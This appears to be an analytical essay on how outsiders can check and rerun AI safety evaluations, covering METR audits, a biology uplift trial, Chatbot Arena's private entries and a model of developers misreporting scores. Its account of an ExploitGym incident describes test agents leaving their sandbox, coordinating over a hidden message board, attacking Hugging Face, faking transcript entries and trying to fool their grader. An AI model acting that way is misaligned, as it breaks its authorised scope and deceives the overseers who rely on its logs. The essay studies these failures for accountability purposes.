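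For models still on sale, secrecy is the bigger problem. Developers won't give their weights to every auditor, so they usually let outsiders send requests to their servers instead. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a guide for setting up Codex, OpenAI's harness. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review its post. METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

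The outsider must also trust that the model answering the outsider's requests is the one the developer tested. The developer could partly address this by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights at the time of the test, a short code that changes if the weights do. An inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint of the weights on the server.

Publishing the tasks would make reruns easy but would soon spoil the test for later models. METR has made only 34 of its roughly 230 tasks public. Without those 34, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from just under 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of machine-learning problem found in several of them. Outsiders can't verify either explanation. *How to game the METR plot* argues that even disclosing the topics reveals too much. It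 counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, all with public topics, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally.

Secrecy protects a test only if the developer doesn't have the tasks either. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, but OpenAI commissioned the original 300 questions and has the solutions to all except a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. In the hacking example, the developer wrote the tasks itself, so an outsider who reran the test could confirm the procedure but would need new tasks to rule out that the model just happened to find the original ones hard.

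Reruns also take money and time. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 for each of twelve combinations of harness and reasoning effort, or about $360,000 in total. Ten reruns under the Standard harness at the highest reasoning effort would cost about $260,000, a small expense for a developer but a large one for a university. METR needs one to two weeks for each model because it runs every task six times and several people check the runs flagged as possible cheating.

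An outsider on a limited budget should first recalculate the score from the stored results and then regrade the stored transcripts, because both checks are cheap. They would have been enough to find METR's curve-fitting mistake and the leaked files in the hacking test. The outsider can then spend the rest of the budget on repeated attempts at the tasks where something looks wrong. This works only if the developer has kept the transcripts.

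### Inspect logs and the STREAM standard

Logs from UK AISI's Inspect software supply the sampling settings, attempts, transcripts and grader's decisions, which are part of what an outsider needs to rerun a test. They don't include the model or working copies of the virtual machine and harness, so the outsider would need those separately, in the versions the developer used. When the model runs on another company's servers, the log can include only what that company sends back, which may leave out the model's private reasoning.

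McCaslin and colleagues' proposed reporting standard, STREAM, covers basic details of method that may be hard to find in a log or left unstated. But it applies to published reports, and a developer could meet it without keeping any transcripts or code.

A developer that kept its Inspect logs, a copy of the virtual machine, the harness code and the weights, and published a report to STREAM's standard, would have nearly everything in the table. Outsiders would still have to trust it to disclose the runs it excluded. Each test run produces its own log, so a folder that contains only the fourth round of the hacking test looks complete. If the developer sent an outside body a time-stamped fingerprint of each log as soon as the run ended, a fingerprint without a matching log would reveal that a log had been deleted. The fingerprint contains none of the log's contents, so sending it would not disclose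 dangerous tasks or trade secrets. The developer could still run a test and send no fingerprint, but it would have to decide to hide the test before it knew the score.

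## Repeating a biology trial with human participants

An outsider needs files, computing power and the model to rerun the hacking test. Other safety tests also need people, because they measure how much an AI system helps someone do a dangerous job, which researchers call uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. A second team could copy most of the trial, but it could not obtain the AI models of mid-2025 or recruit people with as little experience of them. Even an exact copy might well reach a different conclusion.

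### The trial and its result

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks they worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

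The main outcome, or primary endpoint, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded at all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant when the team counted everyone it had enrolled.

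Because nine successes provide little information, the team fitted another statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI access made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing the results, which normally calls for caution because researchers can then choose among many models, but the alternatives they tried gave similar pooled estimates.

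The paper also reports that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the tasks differently. Anyone comparing a repeat of the trial with the original would need to know which count to use.

### Records for a second team

The team registered the trial before participants began work. It registered the analysis plan later, but before the people analysing the results knew who was in which group. The registration, the plan and the analysis code are all public. The program that assigned people to groups took its seed from random numbers that a US standards agency publishes. The team had fixed in advance which publication times it would use, so nobody could rerun the assignment until it produced the groups they wanted.

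| Record | What it has to contain | Can a later team repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and screening | Advertisements, entry rules, survey of laboratory experience | The rules, yes, but recruits will know AI better |
| Training | Materials for the safety training and the four-hour AI course | Yes, though the AI course will date |
| Laboratory protocol | Task goals, equipment, full list of materials | Yes, with new puzzles where the answers are public |
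| Scoring rules | Pass marks, dated changes, how staff hid each sample's group | Yes |
| Models and access logs | Versions, dates, safeguards, every prompt and search | Only if the companies kept the models and agree |
| Dropouts | Attendance, and the rule for counting people who left | The rule, yes |
| Analysis plan and code | Main outcome, statistical test, programs, individual results | Yes |

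The team changed its scoring rules during the trial. On the second day it added a lower pass mark for the pipetting task because too few people were reaching the next stage. After the laboratory work ended, but before unblinding, it cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, explaining that participants had received too little material to reach it. It also replaced its registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. These changes seem sensible, and the paper discloses them all. But a second team that followed only the original registration would use a stricter threshold for the virus task and probably record fewer successes in both groups.

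The treatment is harder to define. Participants could switch between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic whenever they liked, and the team added GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. "AI access" therefore meant a changing mixture of models. The logs are also incomplete. A photograph of an experiment can help a model work out what went wrong, and Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, they could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models, so some of those people may have sent images to Claude.

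A repeat in 2027 would test newer models on people who have used AI for longer. If the AI group did better, it would be unclear whether the models or their users had improved. A third group could use the 2025 models, but only if the companies still had them and were willing to switch off the safeguards again. The result would be most informative for the cell-culture task, where more than half the participants succeeded. A comparison based on the core sequence would again depend on a handful of people.

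Repeating the trial is also harder because a later analysis published the solution to one step of the DNA task, a puzzle in which participants had to select the right pieces from a set. Participants in either group could now look up the solution, and future models may learn it in training.

According to a personal account by one of the researchers, published by METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and four people worked on it for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes running trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies run before each release. On that schedule, each trial would be a new measurement made by a familiar method, and a steady success rate in the internet-only group would be the best sign that the laboratories and scoring were comparable across trials.

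### How a faithful repeat could disagree

Even if the second team copied everything, including the models and the kind of people, it could still get very different findings that were consistent with the pooled estimate. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both an uplift of 0.9, meaning that AI slightly hindered people, and an uplift of 2, meaning that it doubled their success. The true effect probably lies in that interval, but a new trial's estimate would vary more widely because of the trial's own chance variation.

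The interval for the main outcome is even wider. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If five people in the internet group succeeded again in a repeat trial, 13 in the AI group would have to succeed for the difference to be significant under the team's test.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. If AI did double the odds, an exact replication would miss the effect about 64% of the time, and if two teams each ran such a trial without mistakes, one would detect the effect and the other would miss it about 46% of the time. A trial would need roughly 1,600 people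 in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1.42-fold increase over a 6.6% success rate for the whole sequence.

Whether the cell-culture result was statistically significant depended on which participants were counted. Among all 153 participants, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the P value was 0.025. One more success in the AI group would also have brought the P value for all participants below 0.05. A team repeating the trial therefore needs to know who dropped out and how the original team counted them, and it should compare the size of the effect in the two trials rather than whether each result was significant.

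These findings could affect policy. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out. Their median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

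After seeing the real results, the forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. In a group of 77, that is about five people in 2026 and eight in 2030, both well short of 13. If the forecasters are right, repeats of the same size will keep finding "no significant difference" even if AI is gradually helping more. Pooling the trials would help, but pooling them with the team's own statistical model requires each participant's results.

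### What the transcripts added

Readers could not tell from the trial's published totals why AI helped so little. One popular explanation was that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. The paper's coding of the DNA task seemed to support this. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 were coded as requesting the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task.

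Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had ordered a mix of correct and incorrect items, then used the incorrect ones. The researchers, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-coded all participants by what they used in their last attempt. This left 33 people with the right materials, of whom 29 also used the right method. The re-coding raised the calculated success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to 41%.

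Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate of the share stopped by a wrong choice. The trial's headline result does not change, but bad advice from the models now helps explain it, along with poor lab technique. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced incorrect sequences, but did not show how many people this had stopped. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which is a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial.

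A law requiring only enough detail to replicate the procedure would not have made Active Site keep those conversations and notebooks. A second team could have rerun the trial from the protocol and scoring rules, repeated the coding decision, and drawn the same doubtful conclusion about tacit knowledge.

### Who may read the records

Active Site designed the tasks to be safe. The cells and virus were low-risk, and the steps did not add up to a method for making anything dangerous. The records are more sensitive because they include two months of conversations in which AI models without safety classifiers advised beginners, and evidence of which advice worked. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publishing and authorised the paper. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum,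 an industry body founded by AI companies, so it had a say in publishing a result it had a stake in.

Privacy is a separate problem. Monitoring software recorded how participants used their computers, and surveys and tests covered their age, ethnicity, perfectionism and reasoning ability. The team used pseudonyms, but the participants were mostly students in one city, and some ethnic categories had a single member. Anyone who knew a participant could probably recognise them in a table of individual results. Chat logs are even harder to anonymise because people mention their own lives in them. A team that wants outsiders to check its work should therefore ask participants, when they enrol, to consent to controlled sharing of their data.

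Redacted protocols reach the most readers at the lowest cost, and they may be enough for another team to copy a trial's design. They are much less useful for finding errors. Re-coding the DNA task required knowing exactly which materials each person had used, and a cautious editor would remove that detail first.

An approved reader can work with the full files in a secure room without taking them away. This suits both the conversations and the personal data, provided readers can run their own analysis there and leave with totals that staff have checked. The re-coding would have been close to impossible under rules like those Illinois lets developers impose on auditors, who may have to work without notes or copies. The host also decides who gets access. Two of the four people behind the SecureBio and RAND analysis appear in the trial paper's acknowledgements, and a stranger might have found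 it harder to get in. Published admission criteria would help.

Vetted government readers can see material that is too dangerous to show any other outsider, and they can compare tests from rival companies. But the public has to trust their account of what they found. These readers would also be poor judges of a trial run by their own agency, and METR's post suggests that government AI institutes might run such trials.

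For a trial like Active Site's, it seems best to publish the protocol and code and keep everything else in a secure room. Companies' own tests differ because some elicit dangerous answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 33-participant trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote protocols for virology work and for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, and even the best plans were not fully workable. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on a test about laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%, but that test measured the model alone and not a person using it.

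An outsider would need the plans, the marking guide and each marker's decisions to check Anthropic's scores. The plans are among the few test records that nobody should publish even in part, so government readers are probably the only outsiders who could regrade them.

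## Outside investigators and OpenAI's logs after the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, outsiders read OpenAI's raw test files in bulk because a test had gone badly wrong. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a hacking test much like the invented one. Each agent (one copy of a model working on one task) had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but the agents left each other messages on an internal server, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

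OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a separate account the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They worked this out from records that OpenAI still had, without rerunning the test.

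### What OpenAI handed over

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end, they had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning each agent wrote before acting. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The three took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

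On their first visit, the investigators got only about 280 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, they tested how complete this set was by drawing random messages from the message board, a separate record, and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found the transcripts for three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

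OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, although a few transcripts didn't include the point where the agent wrote the message. They estimated the coverage at "well over 95%", a slightly stronger claim than a sample of 100 can support. Neither the replication clause nor Illinois's audit law provides for this kind of check, in which investigators use a second record, made for another purpose, to find gaps in the first.

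Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out excerpts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol made mistakes that the investigators caught late. It left out much of the data behind one draft chart, and it described a deceptive change to a Hugging Face code repository without making clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that Sol deliberately misled them.

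The outside investigators could not query the main model, an internal research prototype behind about 95% of the agents. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. The transcripts lacked a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock.

### What a rerun would have missed

By August, the test could hardly be rerun. OpenAI had locked away the main model, removed the server that had carried the messages from its test environment, and switched off ExploitGym. Restoring all three might not have reproduced the attack, because it had depended on accidents, such as an agent finding 14 working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left in a public dataset. A failed rerun would therefore not have shown that the original attack didn't happen.

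The transcripts show that some of these agents recognised they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent declined to take part because the activity looked malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. The agents put far more effort into fooling the program they expected to grade them than into hiding from people.

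A rerun is better for measuring how often such behaviour occurs and what prevents it. OpenAI built a test for this afterwards and reports that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope systems when they ran with its production harness and standing instructions. In preliminary experiments, it also replayed stored transcripts through its automatic reviewer, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both results support OpenAI's argument that its commercial products are safer than its test set-up, but no outsider has confirmed them because the investigators' remit did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

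### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted the solutions. Its statement of 21 July described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" (OpenAI, 2026), and its August report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it into passing tasks they believed impossible. They had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol tagged 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and many agents plainly wanted both, so the two explanations differ mostly in emphasis.

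The disagreement over the logs is more serious. Some agents learned to make a transcript show a false command or output. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of their transcripts, over 7%, and learned of it only on their third visit. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from those it gave the investigators. But the investigators believed they had the real transcripts, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about this.

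Every falsified entry the outside investigators found was a small, obvious test, and they saw no agent succeed in changing earlier entries. They could detect the tests because the agents set them up visibly in the transcript and then reasoned openly about whether they had worked. The reasoning text that exposed the falsification is also the material OpenAI was most reluctant to publish.

In the hacking example, an investigator who counts how many successes came from leaked files is relying on the model not having altered the log. Sending an outside body a fingerprint of each log would not help, because the fingerprint would match the falsified log. The developer would have to record each command somewhere the model cannot reach.

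Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the ExploitGym team that 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks are impossible by the intended route. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. If the estimate is right, models have been credited with solving some of the impossible tasks. They may have used an unintended route, since the investigators understand that OpenAI's grader never checked how an agent had obtained the string. Transcripts of the successful runs would show whether they did, and whether OpenAI's ExploitGym scores are too high.

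Neither account establishes why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. But it also reports that agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, that training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased over one of the training runs behind the main model. If training taught the behaviour, similar incidents are more likely than "outlier" implies. An outsider would need the training transcripts to judge whether it did, and the investigators did not have them.

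### Access on OpenAI's terms

The investigation covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI added, and a period that OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover how OpenAI responded to early warnings. OpenAI has disclosed that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff linked the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. The investigation also left out the events of 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, regained control of the message server and then of wider OpenAI systems. Outsiders have therefore not examined the part of the incident that involved the model most closely related to OpenAI's next flagship.

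OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, apart from the scope and terms of their work, and it commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of their drafts. The private version quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

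Investigators who depend on invitations have reason to be gentle. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, and the report's content supports them to some extent, because it contradicts OpenAI on motive and describes conduct that no company would choose to publicize.

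The investigators were already at work nine days after OpenAI made the connection. METR had argued in July for investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It acknowledged that these could take weeks or months, but said narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the law to require access after severe incidents like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

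Such a law would also have to require developers to keep the records. SB 1047's replication clause applied only before release or wider use, so it might not have covered the logs of a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators standing access to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet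 safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted in Formosa Deportiva. The accord did not specify who would pay these outsiders or what they could see.

Negotiations over the pledges quickly turned to what evaluators could publish. The Indian Express cites people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve full texts. Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR than those of the Hugging Face investigation, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*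 quotes Apollo's terms.

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people, four months |
| Access | Transcripts, message board, staff interviews | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, researchers |
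| Main limits | No main model, no training records, nothing after 13 July | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI selects the models and checkpoints |
| Company's power over the text | Could remove any non-public information | Can remove narrowly defined categories, with no veto | Can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
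| Evaluator's answer | Could note removals in agreed wording | Can dispute removals in public | Can explain how removals affect the conclusions |

Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, which is similar to the question about training that the August investigation left open. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, and notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge when it presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord.

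Anthropic's best terms apply only to METR so far. CNA reports that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and that those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. The first partner Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. It also mentions an open letter from evaluators who oppose such commercial ties.

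Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators send the bank examiners, but Anthropic chose METR itself. METR's access also depends on a contract, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand files from a provider, and auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to the material they need from 2028.

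Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's terms let it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the logs.

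## Chatbot Arena: choosing which results to publish

Evaluators embedded in a company can ask how many times it ran a test before publishing a score, but outsiders see only the score. The best-documented case of AI developers choosing among their own results comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, which measure what people like, so a high rank is not evidence that a model is safe or dangerous. Companies could try several versions in private and publish only the best score. A developer could do the same with a safety test, where the most favorable score is the lowest.

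### Private entries

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors who haven't all faced each other. Each model *i* has a strength πᵢ, and the chance that it beats model *j* is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena let companies enter unreleased models under code names and left those entries out of the data it published. To find them, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 entries to Meta, all leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate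 leaderboard for models that process images.

The method is approximate, since a model can be wrong about its maker, and some of the Meta attributions rest on one or two answers. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes competing models and had complained to Arena about how rarely its models appeared. They disclose this. Arena published a reply that disputed several of their claims, but not the count for Meta.

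Arena objected to the charge that private testing was an unstated privilege for a few companies. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted it that April. Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing version didn't, so companies that hadn't thought to ask may not have known they could.

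### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, one of its executives advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, in a post that Willison reproduces. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the published entry in second place. The Maverick that people could download was a different model.

LMArena, as the operator was then known, said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It released more than 2,000 of the contests. The entry's answers in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard Maverick later scored much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors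 large providers, study claims*.

Meta had apparently not broken a written rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the site did not expressly forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not say that the score belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away. A recorded fingerprint of the weights would expose such a substitution in a safety test, but not how many other versions the developer had tried.

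### The size of the gain

Every Arena score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. A company that enters several versions and keeps the top scorer therefore tends to keep a lucky one. If the scores of *N* versions scatter around a common average with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from publishing the best is

gain = σ × c(N), where c is about 1.54 for 10 versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.

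Singh and colleagues simulated this gain and reported two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in their main text. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

The formula gives a σ of about 65 for the summary figure, 27 for the main-text figure and 5 for Arena's. If the contests were even, chance alone would give a σ of roughly 6 after 3,000 votes, so Arena's estimate looks like the gain from entering copies of equal quality. The larger estimates make sense only if the versions differ in quality.

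When the candidates do differ, part of the gain is real because voters prefer the published version. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. This is a fair defence of the score, but it works less well for the ranking, since a company with one entry has to guess which of its candidates voters will like.

The researchers also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is noise. Arena is right about the noise, but a company that keeps the better of two identical entries benefits from that noise. Two different candidate versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. One pair of each kind is too little evidence to estimate the usual gain.

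A few points can matter near the top of the leaderboard. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

Private entries also give companies the questions visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a set of 500 difficult Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objected that another model, not human voters, had judged the answers. The result still suggests that a developer can raise its models' scores on a test by entering it often, without improving them much at other tasks.

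### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, but Arena has done neither. LMArena's September 2025 policy allowed all providers to test multiple variants, and the April 2026 version keeps that rule. Arena still sends the results of anonymous tests privately to the provider, who may withdraw a model before voting is complete.

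Arena also now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until it collects enough new votes. A company that publishes a score for a model just before releasing it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.

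New votes on Chatbot Arena should gradually remove the effect of luck from a published score. But a developer publishes a safety test score once, in the system card, so a lucky score stays there unless an outsider repeats the test.

In October 2026 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also announced a safety-related measure, the Alignment Index, which compares models on failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. If developers can privately test several versions there too, they will be tempted to publish the one with the fewest recorded failures.

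### Five tries at a safety limit

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards unless its model solves fewer than 18 of 100 dangerous tasks. The model's true success rate is 20%, so it should fail the check. If the tasks are independent, the number it solves follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 17 or fewer successes is

P(X ≤ 17) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 17, which comes to about 0.271.

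The model therefore passes a single honest run 27% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance that all five runs fail is (1 − 0.271)⁵, or about 0.206, so at least one run passes 79% of the time. Ten runs would raise this to 96%. The developer can get a passing result this way without inventing a number or altering a transcript.

These figures assume that the model has an independent 20% chance of solving each task. If it always solves 10 tasks, solves 20 others half the time and never solves the rest, its average is still 20, but its scores vary less. A single run then passes 13% of the time, and at least one of five runs passes 51% of the time. A developer that also changes the instructions or token limit between runs could do better than luck alone, as the 16-point drop between the last two rounds of the hacking example shows.

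Suppose the five runs score 22, 19, 16, 24 and 20, and the developer publishes the 16.

| What the reader has | What the reader can work out |
|---|---|
| The published score | The model solved 16 of 100 tasks and passed |
| Full records of the published run | The 16 is correct, and the model solved those tasks without cheating |
| Full records of all five runs | The model solved 101 of 500 tasks, or 20.2%, and the published run was the lowest |

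An outsider who reran the test from the published run's records would most likely confirm its result, because under the usual statistical rule any new result from 16 to 27 agrees with the published 16. The replication clause covered only tests "used in" an assessment, so it arguably required no records of other runs.

A reader who has all five runs can pool them. A model with a true rate of 20% would get a pooled score below 18% only about 12% of the time. The pooled score is still uncertain (the 95% interval is about 17% to 24%), but the developer can no longer present the model as comfortably under the limit.

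A stricter rule would also help, even without more records. The interval around a score of 16 out of 100 runs from 10% to 24%. If the developer had to show that the top of the interval was below 18%, the model could solve at most 10 of the 100 tasks and still pass. A model with a true rate of 20% would pass in fewer than 1% of runs, and at least once in five runs only about 3% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 12%, safely under the limit, would pass only about a third of the time, so developers would need many more tasks.

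### When misreporting pays

Let *G* be what the developer gains by publishing the 16 instead of the 20.2%, *F* the total cost if someone catches it, and *p* the probability of that happening. A developer that looks only at the money will misreport whenever

G > p × F.

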